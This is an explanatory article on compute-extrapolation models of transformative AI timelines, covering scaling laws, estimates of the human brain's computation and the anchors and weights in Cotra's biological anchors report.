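# Compute-extrapolation models of transformative AI timelines: how they work and where they are ambiguous

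## What compute-extrapolation models claim

Compute-extrapolation models forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform society. They compare the amount of computation, or "compute", that developers will be able to afford to use for training an AI model with an estimate of the amount that human-level performance requires. The forecast date is when affordable compute reaches that requirement. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or the "biological anchors report", which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report derives the requirement from the human brain and from evolution.

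### Training a model and running it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input (such as a photograph or the start of a sentence) into an output (such as a label or a guess at the next word). Training sets these parameters. Software feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the network's guesses are good. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes training as trial and error on a massive scale and contrasts it with ordinary programming, in which a person writes out every step. When the model is run after training, the parameters stay fixed and the network computes an answer for each request.

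Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, which forecasters count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The speed of a chip or a brain is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Its running compute is the amount the finished model needs in use, either per second or per task.

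A rule of thumb relates these quantities for language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out the corrections. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the model involves only the prediction step, at about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so Chinchilla would have to process about four trillion tokens before its running compute equalled its training compute. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the A100 chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, one A100 would need nearly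 two centuries for the training run, and a thousand would need about ten weeks.

Quantities in this field vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three orders of magnitude more than Chinchilla.

### Scaling laws

Forecasters single out compute partly because extra compute has improved AI models in a regular way. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power of compute,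 provided that developers divide the compute well between model size and data:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and tokenization. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The result became influential because the trend held across eight orders of magnitude in compute. The review *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that such a long trend lets developers predict the performance of a very large, expensive model from small ones.

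Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. They tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times as large, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Loss also cannot fall to zero, because text is never perfectly predictable, so many later formulas add a floor, L∞, giving L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings. Extending the line by another ten orders of magnitude goes well beyond what the experiments covered.

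Loss is also an imperfect guide to useful ability. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than a hundred training runs. A typical token's loss stays flat, drops abruptly and then levels off, and the smooth overall curve is the sum of many such drops. Whole skills may behave similarly. Some have appeared suddenly as models grew, although critics attribute the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this dispute.

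Loss also leaves out part of modern training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A scaling law thus relates compute to prediction error, and forecasting human-level work requires a separate estimate of the compute that such work needs.

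### Transformative AI

The event to be dated is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who also allowed the agricultural revolution as a yardstick and added a more detailed test with three alternatives:

- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
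- AI systems that could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

None of the three requires a machine that matches people in every respect.

The bar for "transformative AI" is higher than many readers assume. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, possibly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Researchers also use the term in different ways, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes three levels of societal change that "transformative" might denote. Economists tend to express the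 idea in terms of growth rates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, which they compare to the acceleration of the industrial revolution.

Karnofsky's test covers both what AI systems could do and how they have changed the world, and years may separate the two. A capability exists once some system can perform a task. Deployment follows when organisations use the system, and the economy changes when they use it widely enough to affect output, wages or growth.

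Davidson's report describes some of what can come between a gain in AI capability and its effect on the economy. It counts AI as able to perform a task "readily" only if organisations could make the necessary workflow changes profitably and within a year. Even then, fully automating the task takes enough compute to run AI that matches the combined output of everyone who does it. Physical inputs can also limit output. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited AI thinking would raise gross domestic product only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stayed at their present level. Regulation may add further delay. A rapid gain in capability could therefore take decades to spread through the economy, but it could also spread quickly if organisations adopt more advanced systems faster than they adopted earlier ones.

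### The crossing formula

Compute-extrapolation models are most directly about capability. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated guide to Cotra's report, Cotra asks when an AI project could get enough compute to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many running copies would have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. The answer depends on how much compute the training would take and how much a project could afford.

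Let S(t) be the supply, the largest amount of training compute that a project could use in year t. Supply grows as computation gets cheaper and budgets rise, and modellers usually count better algorithms as additional supply ("effective compute"). Let R be the requirement, the amount of compute at which human-level or transformative AI becomes possible. Since nobody knows R, the modeller assigns it a probability distribution, the requirement distribution. The forecast is

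P(t) = Pr[R ≤ S(t)]

or, in words, the probability that the requirement lies at or below the supply available in year t.

As an invented example, suppose R is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ FLOP, while supply S is 10²⁷ FLOP and grows tenfold every two years. Supply already covers two of the ten orders of magnitude, so P starts at 20%. It reaches 50% after six years, when S is 10³⁰ FLOP, and 100% after sixteen. Raising the whole range for R tenfold would delay each of these dates by only two years, so even large errors in R have a fairly small effect. P rises gradually because the modeller is uncertain about R, and this does not indicate whether the effects of AI would themselves arrive gradually.

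The formula assumes that compute is the main constraint on AI. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives two reasons for this. First, if developers scale model size and data together, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the need for data grows only with the square root of compute. Second, progress in algorithms may also depend on compute for experiments, though the article makes this point only tentatively. Karnofsky notes that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could prove prohibitively difficult. In that case, S(t) could pass R without transformative AI following. Transformative AI could also arrive before S(t) reaches R, if somebody finds a far more efficient method than the brute-force training that Cotra's report considers.

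Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores extend the trend in test results directly, without estimating how much compute transformative AI would require. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides one scale for doing this, which combines results from many tests and assumes nothing about training compute. In surveys, experts give a date directly. Karnofsky distrusted surveys because respondents mostly seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that could be investigated.

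### The claim about the two ends

The formula comes with a claim that AI's effect on society is near zero when S is far below R and transformative when S is far above R. "Near zero" means small compared with the industrial revolution's effect, so the effect of software that filters spam or labels photographs still counts as negligible.

Karnofsky illustrates both extremes. By the estimates in Cotra's report, a large AI model before 2020 was roughly the size of a honeybee's brain, far too small to take over the work of scientists. At the other extreme, a project might perform as many computations as all animals in history combined, and so re-create the progress natural selection made toward the human brain. Cotra's median estimate for that total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The claim is about amounts of compute that differ by many orders of magnitude, and it does not specify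 how the transition between them would look.

### Three meanings of "human-level compute"

Applying the claim also requires knowing what kind of quantity R is, and the phrase "human-level compute" can refer to at least three.

A figure for the human brain's compute can refer to any of three quantities. The first is the rate at which a brain computes. Davidson's report cites 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a standard median estimate and calculates that ten rented A100 chips would match it for about $10 an hour. The second is the total over a lifetime. A brain working at that rate performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The third is the compute needed to train an artificial network of comparable ability. Cotra assumed a network that runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. Her median estimates for training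 such a network range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience it takes to determine whether a change to the network has improved its performance.

The training estimates exceed the lifetime total by 7 to 14 orders of magnitude, so "AI has reached human-level compute" can be true in one sense and far from true in another. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, but he considered this of very limited relevance to forecasting what AI could do. In compute-extrapolation models, R is a training total, but the brain's processing rate still matters a good deal because the lifetime figure is that rate multiplied by time, and Cotra's training estimates start from a network that runs at a similar rate.

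## How much computation the human brain performs

Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers cannot directly measure a brain's speed in FLOP/s. They instead estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what the brain does, and their estimates range from about 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Much of this work goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who started from the retina, some of whose functions robot-vision programs could already perform.

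### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries signals about edges and movement in one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in a comparable patch, and that the retina processes about ten images per second. Hence

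10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second, for the whole brain. An instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same unit, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.

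Moravec used chess to support this figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This support is weak because an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible and would have supported a brain estimate ten times as high.

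Both steps of the retina calculation are open to challenge. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although Carlsmith suspects that they use far more computation than necessary.

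The estimate for the whole brain depends on how one scales up from the retina. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Carlsmith calculates that scaling up Moravec's retina figure can give anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. Moravec defended scaling by size on the grounds that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

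### What Moravec predicted

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold in a quarter of a century, and his dates moved with it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history:

| Period | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
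| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first figure came from comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the 1980s Moravec instead estimated the retina's computation and scaled it up to the whole brain by number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, which raised the estimate by a final factor of ten.

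The change in Moravec's assumed budget affected his forecast more than the change in his brain estimate. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the 1990s he assumed the machine would have to cost less than a person, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" could already do. His estimate of the computation required had grown by a factor of 100, while the budget he allowed had shrunk by a factor of more than a million. Between the last two rows of the table, the operations he required per dollar rose a hundredfold, but the forecast date hardly moved because new data showed that computing costs were falling faster than he had thought.

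The 1998 paper forecasts that cheap machines will have the required *hardware* in the 2020s, but it gives a later date for machines that match people at everything. Moravec compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction among the peaks, and rising computer power to a flood. He wrote that, at the rate of the time, the flood would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2050.

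Moravec did not keep the two apart consistently. His 2004 account presents the whole series as predictions of when human-level robotic intelligence would arrive. He also believed that hardware largely set the pace, writing in *Power and Presence* that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power" (Moravec 1998). As evidence, he pointed out that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank so much that their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Programs that read text and recognised speech appeared soon after that figure began to double every year.

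John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, held the opposite view. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also thought existing computers could reach human level if somebody programmed them well enough. If McCarthy was right, the date on which hardware matches the brain is of little use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The prices below show that Moravec's hardware forecast was close, but this does not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky has since used Moravec as an example of a failed forecast.

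The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument with a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to a list of his predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in 2020, computers to simulate an entire brain in 2025, and machine intelligence to match human intelligence in 2030. Carlsmith puts the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought only about a thousandth of what Kurzweil had forecast. The same chip provided ten times Moravec's mid-1980s target of 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000.

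Kurzweil's best-known date, a "singularity" around 2045, depends on the world's total computation. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by the research group AI Impacts, he assumed that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computation. Each year's purchases would then provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, ten billion times his estimate for one human brain.

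### Carlsmith's four methods

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy as groundwork for Cotra's, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares this to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge. Someone who knows of only one bridge across a river can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another like it, but not the smallest number that any bridge would need.

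The method to which Carlsmith gives most weight, the mechanistic method, counts the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing: one for a simple model, in which a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's activity by a set amount, and the rest as a margin for complications. This gives

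10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

If fairly simple models of neurons are good enough, the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires falls within a similar range. The computation needed for learning plausibly does too. The brain also signals through other processes, such as slow-spreading chemicals and the activity of glia, cells that mainly support the neurons. Carlsmith judges that these would add little to the total, because most of them are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary spikes.

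Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, the total would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

The functional method, which comes from Moravec, takes the computation a computer needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Besides the retina, Carlsmith tries the visual cortex, which he compares with EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies images. Running it on ten images a second takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up, he guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the network would need to match people fully. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and they give totals between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Their agreement with the mechanistic range is mildly reassuring at most.

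The limit method derives an upper limit from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ with 8-bit numbers. This limit would be firm if the brain computed in the same way, but it may not, and in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several experts were confident that the brain is far below it.

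Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. The method compares how fast information moves around a brain with how fast it moves around a computer, and assumes that a well-designed system has enough computation to make use of its connections. One such comparison puts the brain's computation at or below that of a single V100 GPU, about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Another gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

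Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Davidson's report uses the 10¹⁵ figure. That figure could be far off, because neuroscientists disagree about how detailed a model of a neuron has to be. Carlsmith stresses that the numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### Simulating the tissue or reproducing the function

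Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ instead of 10¹⁵, so that at most about 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses per second, and allows one FLOP for each. That gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he calls a "very conservative upper bound". He would cut it by perhaps another factor of 100, because well-written software would run the brain's algorithm directly instead of imitating neurons. He admits he doesn't justify the size of this cut, but the 10¹⁴ figure does not depend on it.

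Byrnes points out that an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so by January 2023 a high-end home computer had nearly reached the speed that Moravec had forecast for the end of the decade. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such PC could run AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This estimate assumes that researchers learned how to build such an AI a few years earlier and have since made it efficient, so the first human-level system could need far more computing power. His main worry is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate by using more computation.

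Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They start from the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ in Cotra's report and add about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complex than the units of an artificial network. They argue that a synapse would not need its hundreds of proteins if it only stored a single number, and they cite Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to predict the firing of one cell from the cortex. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then add two more orders of magnitude because a neuron computes all the time, including when it does not fire.

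This last objection is only partly fair to Carlsmith, who does charge for firing decisions at every time step. His table of neuron models shows how much depends on the level of detail:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10² | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a simple model of spiking | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
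| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |

Moravec's estimate works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He knew this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but he meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

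The estimates differ mainly because the low ones count the computation needed to get the same results as the brain, while the high ones count the computation needed to reproduce the behaviour of its cells. For human-made devices, these two amounts can differ enormously. Carlsmith considers applying the mechanistic method to a V100 chip without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that switch about 10⁹ times a second, so allowing one FLOP per switch would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, lower by a factor of 200,000. Byrnes's example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, whereas emulators that just played the same games well ran on 25-megahertz machines.

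Reproducing the brain's function is the more relevant standard for forecasting AI, since an artificial scientist would not need realistic synapses. Some evidence suggests that this could take less computation than simulating the brain in detail. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that about ten variables can describe the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons, and evolution was limited to slow, unreliable components. He finds the arguments for compute budgets below his range more convincing than those for budgets above it.

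Still, engineers can take a shortcut only if they know, or can get a training process to discover, what the tissue is computing. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Lack of computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Human-level AI could therefore be very hard to build even if a low estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is correct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also allow for AI needing more or less computation than their figure for the brain, and give an 80% chance that the amount will be within four orders of magnitude of that figure.

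### What the dispute does to a date

The faster compute grows, the less this disagreement changes the forecast. If available compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, raising the requirement by *k* orders of magnitude moves the forecast date *k*/*g* years later. The table shows how far each estimate would move a date based on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with everything else unchanged.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Shift if compute grows tenfold a year | Shift if compute grows tenfold a decade |
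|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 1 year earlier | 10 years earlier |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 1 year later | 10 years later |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 2 years earlier to 2 years later | 20 years earlier to 20 years later |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰–10²¹ | 5 to 6 years later | 50 to 60 years later |

With fast growth, even the full gap between the Byrnes estimate and the Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate shifts the forecast by only six or seven years. With slow growth, the same gap shifts it by 60 or 70 years, so the choice of brain estimate largely determines the forecast.

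Hardware improvements alone would produce growth close to the slow rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the computation a dollar buys has been growing by about 27% a year, or tenfold in just under a decade. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip delivers about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour. Running the equivalent of one brain would then cost $2.50 an hour at Carlsmith's figure, which is well below most wages in rich countries. It would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure, and hardware progress at 27% a year would take roughly four to five decades to bring that down to $25. Growth near tenfold a year is possible only if budgets also grow and algorithms improve.

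The shifts in the table also assume that the compute requirement is proportional to the brain's speed. This is true of the compute needed to run an AI system and of the total computation in a human lifetime. It may not be true of training, because a larger network may also need more data. If data grows in proportion to network size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a tenfold error in the brain's speed becomes a hundredfold error in training compute, and every shift in the table doubles.

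## From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra's report starts from the brain's computing speed and ends with a probability distribution for the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, but it is unclear which part of biological history counts as its training. Cotra works out six answers, which she calls anchors, and weights each by how plausible she finds it.

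### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor treats growing up as the training run. It starts from the computation that a brain performs by age 32, when Cotra assumes that a person is fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that AI could learn as efficiently as a child, so she set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP.

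She chose the size of that adjustment "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had good reasons to make one. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Babies may also inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which an AI model would have to acquire in some other way.

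Cotra then made a second adjustment. AlphaStar's training run cost only about $1 million, and she reasoned that if a slightly larger run could produce a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the biological figure. The whole difference comes from her judgements about AI's inefficiency and companies' behaviour.

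### From brain speed to network size and data

Three of the other anchors estimate what it would cost to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size by 2020 methods. They share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the network uses per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

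Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she explained that this combines two adjustments. A transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which might reduce the figure by a factor of ten, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and record less detail. The comparison depends on the measure, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make.

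Cotra derives the parameter count from F. In typical networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations each time the network processes an input. She assumes 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and how quickly they react. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, so a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value is about 3 × 10¹⁴, within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain.

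For the data, Cotra relied largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 as central values:

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points

That is about two data points per parameter. With α at 0.8, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed changes the training requirement by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63, instead of 100.

### How horizon length moves the result

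With a horizon of one subjective second, these values give

10¹⁶ FLOP × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Every tenfold increase in H raises the total tenfold. Cotra considered values of H from one second to 10⁹ seconds plausible and split this range into three parts of three orders of magnitude each. Within each part, she gave every order of magnitude the same probability. The table compares the formula's result at the middle of each part with the median Cotra reports.

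| Horizon | Range | Middle | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Cotra's medians come from combining probability distributions for all the factors, so they need not equal the product of the central values. They are best read as accurate to about an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives 10³² FLOP for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. By Cotra's figures, the requirement rises about ten-million-fold from the short horizon to the long one, although the network stays the same size.

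Horizon length depends on how soon feedback shows whether a change to the network improved it. When a language model predicts the next word, feedback comes immediately, so the horizon is about a second. For a model that handles customer service calls, Cotra thought the horizon would be at most the few minutes a call lasts, and probably much shorter, since most of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English.

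Cotra expected longer horizons for a model that could learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training methods need far more experience than a person does, and decades of work had not changed this much. She therefore thought researchers would have to use meta-learning, which means training a model on many learning problems until it develops its own efficient way of learning. If each problem takes months to work through, each data point contains months of experience. She cited evolution as a precedent, because natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years.

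Her example is a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million, which in Cotra's view explains why nobody had done it.

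She also gives reasons why horizons might turn out shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that tends to work out well later, much as adults praise children for doing homework.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together.
- Skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
- Long-term strategy may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

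A real training run would mix skills with different horizons, and the average can depend heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction *q* of the data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 10⁹ seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. Training compute differs by about five orders of magnitude between these two cases, and Cotra had no data for estimating *q*. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

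### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ FLOP but sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might search in a similar way. The horizon is between 1 and 32 years, and the median training requirement is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. Each parameter would have to control millions of times as many operations as it does in existing networks, which would probably require a much better understanding of how genes shape the brain. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon. Her video-game example is evidence against both versions. If genome size determined the cost, a model that learned new games quickly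 would have cost less than $3 million to train, and attempts to build one should have succeeded by 2020.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

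Nematodes can represent the whole animal kingdom because there are so many of them. By these estimates, they together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than all humans alive today.

### The weights

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
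| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
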